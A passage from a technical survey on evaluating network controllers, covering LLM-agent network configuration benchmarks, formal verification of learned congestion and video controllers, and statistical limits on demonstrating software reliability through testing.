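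GPT-5 succeeded in 60% of runs on the simplest task, which used the routing protocol RIP, but in only 13% to 17% of runs on harder protocols. Twabi and colleagues say they ran each task 25 times per model, but their totals are consistent with 15 runs. The 60% is probably 9 successes in 15 runs, so its confidence interval is about 25 percentage points either way.

A run counts as a meltdown if the agent shows signs such as repeating the same command four times in a row or issuing three destructive commands within five. GPT-5 had the highest meltdown rate partly because it kept working longer. Llama-3.3 usually stopped before such a pattern developed.

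### Checking the tasks before use

*NetConfArena* (Liu, Xie and colleagues, August 2026) tests agents on tasks that involve several routers and the command languages of real equipment makers, whereas NetArena's routing tasks use one router and ordinary Linux commands. Liu, Xie and colleagues solve each task in an emulator before giving it to an agent, to check that the task is possible and that its tests are correct.

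The researchers build tasks from manuals, tutorials and practice exercises:

1. A language model extracts the network layout, the request and a reference solution, and writes one test for each part of the request. Human reviewers check the result.
2. A program builds the network in an emulator that runs the makers' own router software. It applies the reference solution and runs the tests. If something fails, the language model revises the task and the program tries again.
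3. The researchers turn addresses, interface names and similar details into variables, so one template can produce many versions of a task.

A reference solution that passes in the emulator proves that the task is solvable, so a second agent isn't needed as a validation policy. The passing solution is weaker evidence that the tests reject bad solutions. The tests check for unwanted behaviour only where the request explicitly forbids it, so, as Liu and colleagues acknowledge, an agent could pass every test and still break connections elsewhere.

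Five versions of each of 96 templates made 480 tasks. Four models attempted each task once with "thinking" (written reasoning before each action) switched on and once with it off, for 3,840 runs in all.

| Model | Average share of tests passed, thinking off / on | Tasks with every test passed, thinking off / on |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 33.7% / 45.7% | 4.6% / 9.4% |
| Qwen3-32B | 65.6% / 72.8% | 23.3% / 42.1% |
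| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 91.4% / 93.3% | 65.6% / 79.4% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 96.1% / 86.2% | 85.2% / 73.8% |

DeepSeek released a preview of V4 in April 2026, so these results cover newer models than NetArena's or NetAgentBench's. They don't show that DeepSeek-V4-Pro is better than GPT-5 at running networks, because the two models were tested with different tasks, tools and turn limits.

DeepSeek-V4-Pro performed worse with thinking enabled, largely because it stopped early. In 7.9% of runs, it submitted the task without trying to configure anything. It sometimes sent several actions in one turn, which the interface doesn't allow, then submitted the task when it received the error message. Injecting only network faults might never reveal this kind of failure, so tests should also include rejected commands and other tool errors.

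The 20-turn limit also affects how to read the results. With thinking off, DeepSeek-V4-Pro passed 85.2% of tasks but correctly submitted only 73.1%. In about 12% of runs, then, it configured the network correctly but ran out of turns before submitting.

Small changes to a task often changed the result. Versions of the same template differ only in details such as addresses, but differences between versions accounted for 57% of the variation in scores in the median setting. Some of this variation may be due to chance, since each agent attempted each version only once.

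### A correct network reached by a bad route

Liu and colleagues publish one successful run in full. Four routers form a square, with Core and Eason at opposite corners, each connected to both Aria and Brick. Core also hosts three networks, called A, B and C here. The agent has to make all traffic for A enter Core from Brick's side, make Brick reach B through Eason instead of over its direct link to Core, and let Aria and Brick, but not Eason, reach C.

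The routers use RIP, which picks the path with the fewest hops and treats 16 hops as unreachable. In turn 4, the agent adds a rule that makes A look five hops further away on the link from Core to Aria, so that Aria uses the longer route. In turn 5, it tries to hide C from Eason with a second rule on the same link, which adds 16 hops to C. The router accepts this command without an error, but the new rule replaces the old one.

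The agent waits 30 seconds, checks the routes and finds that the change has backfired. It removes the new rule, restores the old one and blocks C on Eason's own links instead. In turn 19 it submits the task, and the network passes every hidden test.

| Requirement | After the change in turn 5 | At submission |
|---|---|---|
| Aria avoids its direct link to reach A | Broken | Met |
| Aria can reach C | Broken | Met |
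| Eason can't reach C | Broken | Met |

This run gets full marks when scored on its final state, the same as a run that placed every rule correctly the first time. But on a live network, people connected to Aria would have been unable to reach C for several turns.

Checking after every action would reveal the problem, but only with suitable constraints. If NetArena's constraint set $C$ included all the requirements in the table, every run would fail, because Aria can't reach network C at the start either. A better constraint is that once Aria has a route to network C, no command may remove it. Aria had probably learned the route before turn 5, because Core began advertising network C in turn 2. The agent didn't check, so the test program would have to record the routes itself after each command.

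An agent's mistake can do lasting damage even if the agent later corrects it. If an agent switches off a firewall to test a connection and then switches it back on, the final configuration is correct, but an intruder may have got in while it was off. Bilal and colleagues recommend reporting violations in intermediate states separately from final recovery, and not letting high accuracy offset a safety violation.

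### Which claims does a score support?

Bilal and colleagues arrange tests on a ladder of realism with five levels.

| Level | What the agent does | What a good result supports |
|---|---|---|
| Static questions | Answers questions about logs, faults or configurations | It can write plausible answers about operations |
| Replay of tool use | Chooses queries, which the tester scores for usefulness, order and cost | It can gather evidence efficiently |
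| Sandbox | Changes a simulated or copied network | Its changes work and follow policy in controlled conditions |
| Live test bed | Works on a running system with noisy and changing data | It can cope with tool failures and unclear symptoms |
| Limited live rollout | Changes a small part of a real system, with automatic reversal | It can make limited changes and recover from bad ones |

NetArena's planning tasks are sandbox tests, since the agent's code changes a model of a data centre. NetAgentBench, NetConfArena and NetArena's repair tasks have some features of a live test bed because they run real networking software. But they don't reproduce the noisy alerts and unreliable measurements of a working network, so their results mainly support claims about controlled conditions. Zhou and colleagues say that success in an emulator doesn't show that an agent is ready for deployment.

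High scores on static questions are even weaker evidence. Zhou and colleagues' comparison of benchmarks lists 100% correctness for NetConfEval, a set of 3,200 static configuration tasks, and 44% for NetArena. The tasks differ too much to compare the scores directly, but an agent that can write a correct configuration may still fail when it has to investigate a fault and act on what it finds.

### Are these benchmarks stress tests?

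Language-model agents that run networks mostly aren't fuzz tested or stress tested. NetArena draws its tasks at random, which resembles unguided fuzzing. NetAgentBench and NetConfArena use tasks like those in training courses and manuals. None of the three uses an agent's past failures to choose harder tasks. Zhou and colleagues propose this as a future use of NetArena, with a search program that adjusts network size, fault type and task complexity. FaulT-Bench is closer to a stress test because it includes deliberately misleading tickets, but these were chosen by hand.

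In all four benchmarks, the faults are in place before the agent starts. After that, the network changes only through the agent's commands and the routers' responses to them. A real network can change while the agent is deciding what to do. For example, a link might fail after the agent reads the routes but before it changes them. The agent's plan would then be based on old information, as the delayed program's was in the AWS outage.

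Bilal and colleagues recommend injecting faults on live test beds and measuring whether the agent contains the damage or spreads it. They describe AIOpsLab, a benchmark that deploys cloud services, injects faults and scores how well an agent detects, locates and repairs them. Testing how an agent handles changes during a run would also require varying when each fault arrives.

Combining ten faults, 12 turns at which each could arrive, five wordings of the request and four kinds of tool error gives 2,400 tests. At 15 minutes each, they would take 25 days on one emulator, or about four months if each were run five times. Guided search could reduce the number of tests, but random variation in the agent's behavior would mislead the search, as noisy emulator scores do.

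An easier step would be to report how often an agent passes every version of a task, as well as its average score. If an agent has an independent 85% chance of passing each of five versions, it will pass all five only about 44% of the time.

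## What can formal verification prove that testing cannot?

Formal verification can prove that a policy never makes a certain kind of bad decision for any input in a stated range. Testing can find such decisions but can't show that there are none. Even if a fuzzer runs a million traces without a failure, the next one may still fail. A proof covers every input in the range, even if there are infinitely many, but it holds only under its assumptions.

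Earlier researchers had noticed that Pensieve, a learned video controller, rarely chose one of its six bitrates. Dethise, Canini and Narodytska proved in *Analyzing Learning-Based Networked Systems with Formal Verification* that no input makes that bitrate the policy's top choice. Testing Pensieve on more videos could have made this claim more plausible but couldn't have proved it.

They write a property as a condition on the input and a condition on the output:

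$$(\text{pre}(x) \wedge y = NN(x)) \Rightarrow \text{post}(y).$$

The property to verify is that whenever a neural network's input $x$ meets one condition, its output $y$ meets another. A verifier searches for an input that meets the first condition but produces an output that violates the second. If it finds one, anyone can reproduce the failure from that counterexample. If it proves that none exists, the property holds. Often it runs out of time before it can do either.

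### A network small enough to verify by hand

Each unit in a neural network multiplies its inputs by weights, adds the results and a constant, and usually applies a simple function to the sum. Verifiers work best with the rectifier, $\max(0, z)$, which replaces negative sums with zero.

A toy congestion controller has one input, the queueing delay $d$, scaled so that 0 is an empty queue and 1 is a very long one. Its single unit computes $h = \max(0, 2d - 1)$, and its output is $y = 0.3 - h$. A positive $y$ grows the congestion window and a negative $y$ shrinks it. The property to verify is that the window does not grow when $d$ is between 0.75 and 1.

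We can prove this by passing the whole interval through the network. If $d$ lies in $[0.75, 1]$, then $2d - 1$ lies in $[0.5, 1]$. The rectifier leaves these positive values unchanged, so $y$ lies in $[-0.7, -0.2]$. The window therefore shrinks at every delay in the range. For the wider range $[0.25, 1]$, the sum lies in $[-0.5, 1]$, the rectifier cuts this to $[0, 1]$, and $y$ lies in $[-0.7, 0.3]$. The proof fails for this range, as it should, because a delay of 0.25 gives $y = 0.3$ and the window does not shrink.

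With more units, a proof can also fail for a safe controller. Suppose we add a second unit, $g = \max(0, d)$, and change the output to $y = g - h - 0.35$. For $d$ in $[0.75, 1]$, $g$ lies in $[0.75, 1]$ and $h$ in $[0.5, 1]$, so the upper bound on $y$ is $1 - 0.5 - 0.35 = 0.15$. The true maximum is $-0.1$, so the controller is safe, but the bound is too loose to prove it because it combines the largest $g$, which occurs at $d = 1$, with the smallest $h$, which occurs at $d = 0.75$.

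Cutting the range into slices tightens the bound. With five equal slices, the first covers delays from 0.75 to 0.8 and gives a value of at most $0.8 - 0.5 - 0.35 = -0.05$. The other slices give lower values, so the proof now succeeds, but it takes five calculations instead of one. With many inputs, the number of slices can grow very quickly.

An exact solver avoids loose bounds by treating each rectifier as a switch that passes the unit's sum through when on and outputs zero when off. In the toy example both switches stay on, so the output simplifies to $y = 0.65 - d$ and the solver finds its maximum, $-0.1$, directly. However, $n$ switches have up to $2^n$ settings. Good solvers rule out large groups of settings at once, but their worst-case running time still grows exponentially with $n$.

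### whiRL: checking several decisions in a row

Controllers act repeatedly, so a proof about one decision may not be enough. Eliyahu, Kazak and colleagues (2021) built whiRL to check sequences of decisions (*Verifying Learning-Augmented Systems*). They noted that networking controllers suit verification because they use small neural networks with a few meaningful inputs. Aurora's neural network has 48 units and Pensieve's has 384.

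whiRL uses bounded model checking, which looks for a violation within a fixed number of steps, $k$. The user supplies a set of allowed starting states $I$, a transition rule $T$ that states which inputs can follow which, and a definition $B$ of a bad state. whiRL then asks a solver whether this can be true:

$$\exists x_1, \dots, x_k:\quad I(x_1) \wedge \bigwedge_{i=1}^{k-1} T(x_i, x_{i+1}) \wedge \bigvee_{i=1}^{k} B(x_i).$$

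whiRL checks whether any sequence of $k$ inputs starts in an allowed state, follows the transition rule at every step and includes a bad state. To do this, it joins $k$ copies of the policy into one large network. If one copy has $n$ units, the worst-case amount of computation rises from $2^n$ to $2^{kn}$.

For Aurora, each input contains the last ten readings of three measurements. The transition rule requires the next input to hold the same history, shifted by one place, plus a new reading. The rule puts few limits on the new reading, so the solver may use changes in delay that no real link would produce. A successful proof therefore covers more than the real possibilities, but a counterexample may be spurious because it depends on a change that can't happen.

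Eliyahu and colleagues checked these properties of Aurora and Pensieve:

| Controller | Requirement | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Aurora | On an excellent link, it doesn't stay at the same rate forever | No violation found up to 10 steps |
| Aurora | On an excellent link, it eventually raises its rate | Violated |
| Aurora | It cuts its rate when at least half its packets are lost | Violated in a single step |
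| Aurora | It doesn't keep or raise its rate forever under such losses | No violation up to 8 steps; 9 and 10 timed out |
| Pensieve | With fast downloads, it doesn't stream a whole short video at the lowest quality | Violated at every length from 2 to 8 steps |
| Pensieve | With slow downloads and little video stored, it eventually chooses the lowest quality | No violation from 2 to 8 steps |

In the second Aurora case, the controller kept lowering its rate on an excellent link until it reached the minimum and stayed there. Under packet loss, Aurora can fail to slow down at a given moment, but whiRL found no repeating cycle of up to eight steps in which it never slows down. Longer cycles remain possible. The solver took seconds for three steps and hours for seven or eight, and it exceeded its 24-hour limit for nine.

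Eliyahu and colleagues suspect that Pensieve met only its second requirement because its training reward penalises frozen video much more heavily than low-quality streaming on a fast link.

The third system, DeepRM, schedules jobs on a shared computing cluster. It broke three of four requirements in a single step. For example, it tried to start jobs when the cluster had no free capacity. A simple hand-written rule could block that decision, and Eliyahu and colleagues point out that some of the systems they studied already have such rules. They verified modified versions of the controllers. Aurora originally used a smooth function that the solver couldn't handle, so they replaced it with rectifiers and retrained the network. The original Pensieve and DeepRM chose actions at random from a learned distribution, while the verified versions always take the most likely action.

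### Canopy: proofs during training

whiRL's answer comes after training, and a failed proof gives the developer little help in fixing the controller. Canopy instead measures how close the controller is to a proof and rewards progress during training. Yang, Saxena and colleagues (2024), in *C3*, an earlier version of *Canopy*, describe the method, and the figures here come from that version.

One of their properties resembles the toy example. If the last few queueing delays, scaled from 0 to 1, were all at least 0.75, the controller must not increase its window. At each step, the verifier builds a certificate as follows:

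1. It replaces each recent delay reading with the interval $[0.75, 1]$ and keeps the other inputs, such as throughput and loss, at the values just observed.
2. It passes these intervals through the neural network to get an interval for the output $a$.
3. It converts $a$ to a window with Orca's formula, which Canopy keeps: $W = 2^{2a} \times W_{\text{TCP}}$, where $W_{\text{TCP}}$ is the window that ordinary TCP suggests.
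4. It subtracts the previous window. If the whole interval is zero or below, the certificate is valid for that step.

Suppose the previous window was 100 packets, TCP suggests 110, and $a$ lies in $[-0.4, -0.1]$. The new window then lies between about 63 and 96 packets, so the change lies between −37 and −4 and the step is certified. If the change could lie anywhere from −30 to +10, the step would fail, but the controller would still score 0.75 for that property because three quarters of the interval would be acceptable. During training, the score measures how close the controller is to satisfying the property. Yang and colleagues gave such scores a quarter of the weight in the reward and Orca's usual reward the rest.

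A "certified" controller may not always obey the rule. Across groups of test traces, the verifier could fully certify the high-delay property at 50% to 66% of steps, 2.2 to 3.6 times Orca's share. At the remaining steps, the controller might break the rule for some delays, or the verifier's bounds might be too loose to prove that it doesn't. Each certificate covers every delay in the range, but only for the throughput, loss and other readings observed at that step.

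The rule slowed training to about a fifth of Orca's speed and left the controller's utilisation 7.5% lower than Orca's on highly variable links with deep buffers. But the controller's 95th-percentile delays were 29% to 78% smaller on links with deep buffers. Giving the verifier's score more weight reduced delay further but wasted more bandwidth.

A second version of the controller was trained for robustness: a 5% error in the measured delay should change the window by at most 1%. The verifier could certify this property at 44% to 70% of steps, compared with less than 5% for Orca. The new controller also did better in ordinary tests with random errors of up to 5%, losing at most 2% of its utilisation while Orca lost up to 18%. These results are consistent with Canopy's smaller losses in CCLab's adversarial tests.

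### diffRL: comparing two decisions

A property such as "do not increase the window when delay is high" needs someone to say which decision is wrong in which state. For many states nobody knows the best decision, but engineers may know how two decisions should relate. Zangooei, Weil and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing Symbolic Properties for DRL Agents in Systems and Networking*, use this idea in a tool called diffRL. It checks properties of the form

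$$\forall x \in X,\ l_i \le s_i \le u_i:\quad f(\pi(x), \pi(x + s)) \le d.$$

Here $x$ is any input in a range $X$, $s$ is a small change to it, and $f$ compares the policy's two decisions. A robustness property requires that a small change to the input never alters the decision by much. A monotonicity property requires that changing the input in one direction never moves the decision far in the wrong direction. These are metamorphic relations, like the test that swaps two identical links, but the solver checks every pair of inputs in the range instead of a sample.

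diffRL joins two copies of the policy and lists the pairs of decisions that would break the property. Pensieve has six bitrates, and Zangooei and colleagues count a drop of three or more levels after an increase in measured throughput as a violation. Six pairs of bitrates fit that description. For each one, diffRL asks a solver whether any input could produce it, with a limit of ten minutes.

They studied Pensieve, Aurora and CMARS, a controller that divides a mobile network's radio capacity among groups of users called slices. In the most striking counterexample, a version of CMARS with 30 possible allocations gave a slice 3 units of capacity on a lightly loaded network. Changing its inputs, which run from 0 to 1, by no more than 0.001 raised the allocation to 29 units, which would leave almost nothing for the other slices. Ordinary measurement noise could easily be that large. A tester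 using random inputs would notice the jump only by landing very close to the point where the allocation changes.

Whether the solvers could prove Aurora's properties depended on the input range. All three solvers proved all three properties when each input stayed within 70% of its range. Over the full range, one solver found violations of all three and the others timed out. This version of Aurora has nine inputs, so the smaller range contains $0.7^9$, or about 4%, of the possible combinations by volume. It may also leave out important conditions. In the Pensieve tests, the smaller ranges cut off both ends. If Aurora's did too, and the full latency range started at the minimum latency, the proof would exclude a link with an empty queue.

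Smaller networks were easier to verify. Zangooei and colleagues compared versions of Pensieve with 103,174 and 27,142 parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). Both earned nearly the same reward, but the verifier left about 45% fewer questions unanswered for the smaller one, so a developer who plans to verify a controller has good reason to start with a small network. Adding layers didn't reliably make policies safer. With 15 possible allocations, a three-layer version of CMARS had many more violations than a two-layer one.

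No solver was best on every policy. Gurobi, a general-purpose optimiser, was the only one to resolve every query about the two-layer CMARS policies and about Aurora's full range. On the three-layer policy with 15 allocations, Marabou, which checks the rectifiers case by case, found up to 30% more violations. Alpha-Beta-CROWN, which repeatedly bounds and splits the input range, resolved every query about the three-layer policy with 30 allocations. It tended to prove more cases safe than Marabou but found fewer violations. Only Gurobi and Alpha-Beta-CROWN could run on the larger Pensieve network, and about 60% of the answers there came from one solver while the other timed out.

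### What a proof leaves out

These proofs cover the policy and, in whiRL's case, a simple model of how its inputs change. They don't cover the surrounding software, so a proof about the sender's policy would not have revealed the Linux receiver bug that AdvNet found.

A proof about one sender also doesn't show how that sender affects others. whiRL's loose transition rule allows for almost any effect of competing traffic on Aurora's readings, but none of the properties whiRL checks concern the competitors' throughput. This matters because controllers that behave sensibly alone can share a link very badly. UT Austin's research page *"Solving" Congestion Control* describes a theorem that all controllers so far designed to keep delay within a bound suffer from starvation, an extreme form of unfairness, on paths that are common on the Internet. A proof about a whole class of controllers can show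 that a problem affects all of them, which no single test result could do.

A verified property may be wrong or too weak. A policy that always chooses the same bitrate satisfies every robustness and monotonicity property in the Pensieve study but is useless. A property can also be too strict. Suppose a video player's last three throughput readings, oldest first, were 4, 4 and 4 Mbps. Raising the oldest to 8 increases the average but also makes the connection appear to be getting worse. A controller that then picks a lower bitrate violates the simple monotonicity rule, perhaps for a good reason. Zangooei and colleagues describe how to exclude such cases, but an engineer has to think of them.

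A proof also applies to only one set of weights. As Pensieve's training continued, some properties that the solvers had proved earlier stopped holding. An operator who retrains a controller every week would need to verify it again each time.

### Could anyone verify a language-model agent?

None of these three systems could verify a language-model agent, most obviously because the models are too large. Qwen3-8B, the smallest model in the NetConfArena tests, has about 8 billion parameters, nearly 80,000 times as many as the larger Pensieve network. Language models also rely internally on softmax, a function that turns scores into proportions, which these solvers can't represent exactly. Pensieve uses softmax only at its output, where a verifier can skip it because the highest score always gets the highest probability.

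Even a much faster solver would need a property to check. Properties are easier to define when inputs and outputs are numbers, such as delay and window size, because numbers can be given a range and put in order. Requests written in English have no such range, and router commands have no natural order. Zangooei and colleagues leave unordered actions to future work. A tester can still compare an agent's answers to differently worded versions of one request, as FaulT-Bench does, but this covers only the wordings in the test.

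Proof may be more useful for the agent's output. A router configuration is a short, formal text, and a separate program could check before installation, for example, whether it leaves every office connected. Such a proof would cover only that configuration. It wouldn't show that the agent will propose a good one next time or choose a safe order for its commands.

### Using proofs and tests together

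A solver's counterexample makes a good seed for a fuzzer, but it is a set of readings, and a network test needs an environment trace that produces them. For the Aurora fault on excellent links, a tester could begin with a steady, empty link in an emulator, start the controller at various rates, and mutate the trace until the readings come close to the counterexample. If Aurora then lowers its rate to the minimum, the fault is real. If the search finds no such trace, the counterexample may be spurious, or the search may have missed a trace that exists.

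As Eliyahu and colleagues suggest, the developer can then add the confirmed cases to the training data or write a rule that overrides the policy in those conditions.

Failed proofs also help a tester decide where to test. If a solver proves a property for four fifths of the input range and times out on the rest, tests of that property should concentrate on the unresolved fifth. Testers can still check the proven part for other problems, such as kernel bugs and unfairness.

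Testers can also check the proof's assumptions by recording a controller's inputs during emulated or live runs and checking whether each one lies within the verified range and follows from the previous one under the transition rule. For example, whiRL's rule for Aurora assumes that every step adds exactly one new reading to the history. If a busy computer skips a report and the history stays the same for two steps, the proof doesn't cover what happens next. One recorded violation shows that the model is wrong, but a long record without any only makes the model more credible.

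Developers can use the same recordings to compare the verified policy with the deployed one. If they verified a version of Aurora with rectifiers but deployed the original, they could run both on the recorded inputs and check whether the outputs match. Even if every output matched, the proof wouldn't cover the original, because the two could differ on an unrecorded input. Deploying the verified version avoids this problem, and in the whiRL study that version earned about the same reward as the original.

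## How much reliability does a passed test establish?

Passing a set of tests puts an upper bound on how often a controller is likely to fail in use, but only if the tests are independent of each other and match the conditions of use. Fuzzing isn't designed to meet either requirement. A failure found by fuzzing shows that the controller can fail and that its worst case is at least that bad. The fuzzer may have missed worse conditions. Cubic, for example, lost far more on a trace built against Vegas than on the one built against Cubic itself. Finding a failure also doesn't show how often the controller will fail in use. A fuzzer may report one failure each for a controller that fails in conditions that arise every day and one that fails in conditions that arise once in ten years.

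### What a clean record rules out

Suppose a controller fails in a share $p$ of one-hour runs under real conditions, and a tester draws $n$ independent runs from those conditions. Each run passes with probability $1 - p$, so all of them pass with probability $(1 - p)^n$. After a clean result, the tester can reject, with 95% confidence, every value of $p$ that would produce a clean result less than 5% of the time. The largest value left satisfies

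$$(1 - p)^n = 0.05, \qquad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

To show that fewer than 1 in 10,000 runs fail, the tester needs about 30,000 hours of testing without a failure, or 3.4 years on one test bed. Halving the target failure rate doubles the required time.

| Target: at most one failed hour in | Clean hours needed | Time on one test bed | Time on 100 test beds |
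|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 3,000 | 125 days | 30 hours |
| 10,000 | 30,000 | 3.4 years | 12.5 days |
| 1 million | 3 million | 342 years | 3.4 years |
| 1 billion | 3 billion | 342,000 years | 3,420 years |

If one run fails, the bound rises to about $4.7/n$, so a tester with the 1-in-10,000 target needs about 47,000 runs in total with no second failure.

Simulation can shorten testing. CC-Fuzz's simulator ran about 500 times faster than real time, so 30,000 simulated hours would take two and a half days. But the result would apply to the simulator's re-implementation of the controller on a 12 Mbps link, not to the deployed code.

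A clean record also predicts less than one might expect. Let $\lambda$ be the number of failures per hour, and suppose that the tester begins with no reason to favour one value over another. After $t$ clean hours, the tester's belief about $\lambda$ has the density $te^{-\lambda t}$. The chance of another $t$ hours without failure is then

$$\int_0^\infty te^{-\lambda t} \cdot e^{-\lambda t}\, d\lambda = \frac{1}{2}.$$

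After 3.4 years without a failure, the chance of another 3.4 years without one is only 50%. A failure rate of 1 in 10,000 per hour may also be too high for a large service. With a million connections open at once, that rate would mean 100 failures every hour.

### One run is one test

A congestion controller's decisions during one run share a link, a buffer size and a history, so they can't be counted as independent tests. A controller that acts every 10 ms makes 360,000 decisions in an hour, but an hour without a failure doesn't establish that fewer than 1 in 100,000 decisions go wrong, as it would if the decisions were independent.

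Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, give the formula that such a calculation relies on. If software receives $K$ inputs per unit of time and each has the same probability $p$ of causing a failure, the chance of at least one failure by time $t$ is

$$P_{sys}(t) = 1 - (1 - p)^{Kt}.$$

They warn that the analysis becomes harder if $p$ changes over time. It does change in a control loop, because the chance of a bad decision depends on the queue that earlier decisions left behind. Suppose a controller fails only on links with very small buffers, which make up 1% of all links. An hour on any other link contains 360,000 decisions, none of which test the weakness.

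Separate runs can also depend on each other. If a tester replays one trace 10,000 times in a simulator that gives identical results each time, the 10,000 passes count as one. In an emulator the results vary, but they still concern only that trace. CCLab's ordinary test conditions came from 21 traces. Even if those traces were a random sample of real links and a controller passed on all of them, the 95% bound on its failure rate would be 13%. Replaying the same traces more times would not lower that bound.

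The length of each run matters too. AdvNet found a collapse when BBR and Cubic shared a link, but it took at least 40 seconds to appear. A tester could collect 30,000 hours without a failure from 3.6 million half-minute runs and never see that collapse.

Tests of slower controllers are limited by data rather than computing time. A traffic-engineering system that decides every five minutes makes 360,000 decisions in 30,000 hours. If scoring one decision takes 0.1 s, a computer can score them all in 10 hours. But the test also needs 360,000 realistic demand matrices, which take 3.4 years to record. Consecutive matrices resemble each other, so they provide less evidence than 360,000 independent tests would.

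### The argument from aviation

Butler and Finelli of NASA considered software for aircraft and nuclear plants, which may be required to have a failure probability of one in a billion for a 10-hour mission. A system that reliable fails on average once in 10 billion hours, or about 1.14 million years. Even with 10,000 copies running at once, a tester would expect to wait 114 years for the first failure.

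Butler and Finelli also considered whether a reliability growth model could reduce the testing needed. Such a model tracks how the failure rate falls as developers fix bugs, and extends that trend to predict the rate after the latest fix. In one program from an earlier experiment, the failure probability per input fell from 98% after the first fix to 0.08% after the sixth. Butler and Finelli fitted a line to the logarithms of these figures and found that developers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the target. Finding the 23rd alone would take about 340,000 years of testing. The calculation generously assumes that a trend seen over six bugs continues for another seventeen.

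Butler and Finelli also do not accept that redundancy solves the problem. If two separately written programs each fail once in 1,000 hours, and their failures are independent, both will fail in the same hour only once in a million hours. But they argue that experiments can't establish independence at such low failure rates, and that the other arguments for it are too weak. Independence is especially doubtful for two congestion controllers, since the same sudden loss of bandwidth can make both fail.

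Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, also considered other evidence, including models of a system's structure and arguments from good engineering practice. Combining this evidence with test results lets an engineer justify higher reliability, but not the ultra-high levels that some systems need. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the safety standard IEC 61508 nevertheless highly recommends probabilistic testing for validating software at its strictest safety level, while acknowledging that ultra-high reliability is hard to demonstrate this way.

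These arguments limit how much reliability testing can establish, but many network controllers need much less than that. Butler and Finelli call failure rates between one in 1,000 and one in 10 million per hour "moderate", and a target of 1 in 10,000 falls within that range. *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* (Ashmore, 2014) argues that engineers can measure software reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in all. A video controller that freezes the picture once in 10,000 hours may be acceptable. A well-equipped laboratory could check that rate in two weeks if it had the right conditions to test, but getting those conditions is harder than running the tests.

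### Why a search can't report a failure rate

In the fuzzing benchmark by Kang and colleagues, the walking robot crashed about three times as often in QDFuzz's tests as in random tests of the same policy. The higher crash rate reflects how well QDFuzz chose difficult conditions, and a better fuzzer would have produced an even higher rate.

Kang and colleagues therefore estimated each policy's failure rate separately, from 1,000 random configurations. The robot's rate was 1.6%, with a margin of error of about 0.8 percentage points. But this rate applies only to the benchmark's random terrain. To predict failures in use, a tester needs the operational profile, the probability distribution of conditions that the controller will meet.

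Some proof-based tools produce a figure that is just as easy to misread. ProVe, described by Mazouni and colleagues, divides a policy's input range into small areas and calculates the percentage of the range in which the policy breaks a rule. That percentage equals the failure rate only if every part of the range occurs equally often. A congestion controller that breaks a rule in 1% of the range may break it every day if that 1% contains the delays and loss rates of an ordinary busy evening.

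### Correcting for the choice of tests

Importance sampling is a way to test rare conditions heavily and still estimate a real failure rate. The tester gives each result a weight that depends on how much more often the condition appears in the tests than in use. If condition $x$ has probability $f(x)$ in use and $q(x)$ in the tests, and $F(x)$ is 1 for a failure and 0 for a pass, the estimated failure rate from $n$ tests is

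$$\hat{p} = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} F(x_i)\, \frac{f(x_i)}{q(x_i)}.$$

A long dip in bandwidth just after a video starts might occur in 0.1% of real runs. If a tester includes this condition in half of 1,000 tests and 20% of those 500 fail, the 100 failures make the raw failure rate at least 10%. To estimate the failure rate in real runs, the tester weights each of these failures by the condition's real frequency divided by its test frequency, $0.001/0.5 = 0.002$. Together they add $100 \times 0.002 / 1{,}000 = 0.0002$, or 0.02%, to the estimate. Random testing under real conditions would need about 500,000 runs to produce the same 100 failures.

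Suppose the other 500 tests, run under ordinary conditions, all pass. They add nothing to the estimated failure rate, but by the $3/n$ rule the true failure rate under those conditions could be as high as 0.6%, which is thirty times the rare condition's contribution. So although the tester knows that contribution quite precisely, they still can't promise a total failure rate much below 0.6%. More tests under ordinary conditions would lower that bound more than further study of the dip would.

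Importance sampling also makes demands that most searches don't meet:

- The tester has to know $f(x)$. If the dip really occurs in 1% of runs instead of 0.1%, it adds 0.2% to the failure rate.
- The tests must draw dips in the same proportions as real use. If an adversary picks only the longest dips, the 20% figure is too high.
- Every condition that can cause a failure needs some chance of appearing in the tests. A condition that the trace format can't represent adds nothing to the estimate, however common it is in use.
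- The tester has to know $q(x)$ as well. A genetic algorithm breeds each trace from earlier results, so nobody can easily say how likely it was to generate a particular one.

Testers can avoid the last problem by using the search only to find a dangerous kind of condition. They then specify a distribution that covers it, draw new tests from that distribution, and weight those results instead of the search results.

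### Adaptive stress testing

Adaptive stress testing includes probability in the search itself. Researchers developed it to test aircraft collision-avoidance systems in simulation. Like CCLab's adversary, the search program disturbs the system step by step and learns from a reward. It receives a large penalty if the run ends without a failure. At every step it also receives the logarithm of the probability of the disturbance it chose, so less likely disturbances reduce the total reward more. Adding the logarithms is equivalent to multiplying the probabilities, so the failing run with the highest total reward is the most probable one.

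For example, a controller might fail after three sudden changes in bandwidth, each with a probability of 1 in 100, or after five milder changes, each with a probability of 1 in 10. If the changes are independent, the first sequence has a probability of 1 in a million and the second has a probability of 1 in 100,000. Adaptive stress testing ranks the milder sequence higher because it is more likely, even if the harsher one does more damage.

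The search finds a failure worth fixing early, but it doesn't measure the total failure rate. If the failing sequence it reports has a probability of one in 100,000, and 1,000 other failing sequences each have a probability of one in a million, the others are together 100 times as likely as the reported one. Like importance sampling, the search also depends on a model of how probable each disturbance is.

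Mazouni and colleagues describe a more direct approach called statistical model checking. It runs a policy many times in a model whose events have known probabilities, then estimates how often a property holds and how large the error in that estimate might be. One version tested policies in a simplified car-racing task. Statistical model checking is less efficient than a guided search, but it estimates an actual rate, at least in the model.

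### Where an operational profile comes from

The same controller can have very different failure rates on different networks. The Puffer project streams live television to the public and randomly assigns each viewing session a control algorithm. In *Learning in situ*, Yan, Ayers and colleagues (2020) report that slow connections on Puffer, those averaging less than 6 Mbps, made up 14% of viewing time but 83% of stalls. An hour on a slow connection therefore contained about 30 times as many stalls as an hour on a faster one. If another service had twice the share of slow viewing and nothing else changed, it would have about 80% more stalls with the same software.

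Operators can record conditions on their own networks, but the rarest conditions take the longest to measure. To estimate the frequency of a 1-in-1,000 condition to within about 20%, an operator needs to see it roughly 100 times, which takes about 100,000 recorded runs. Operators can collect these runs while the existing controller serves users normally, but the recordings then reflect that controller's decisions.

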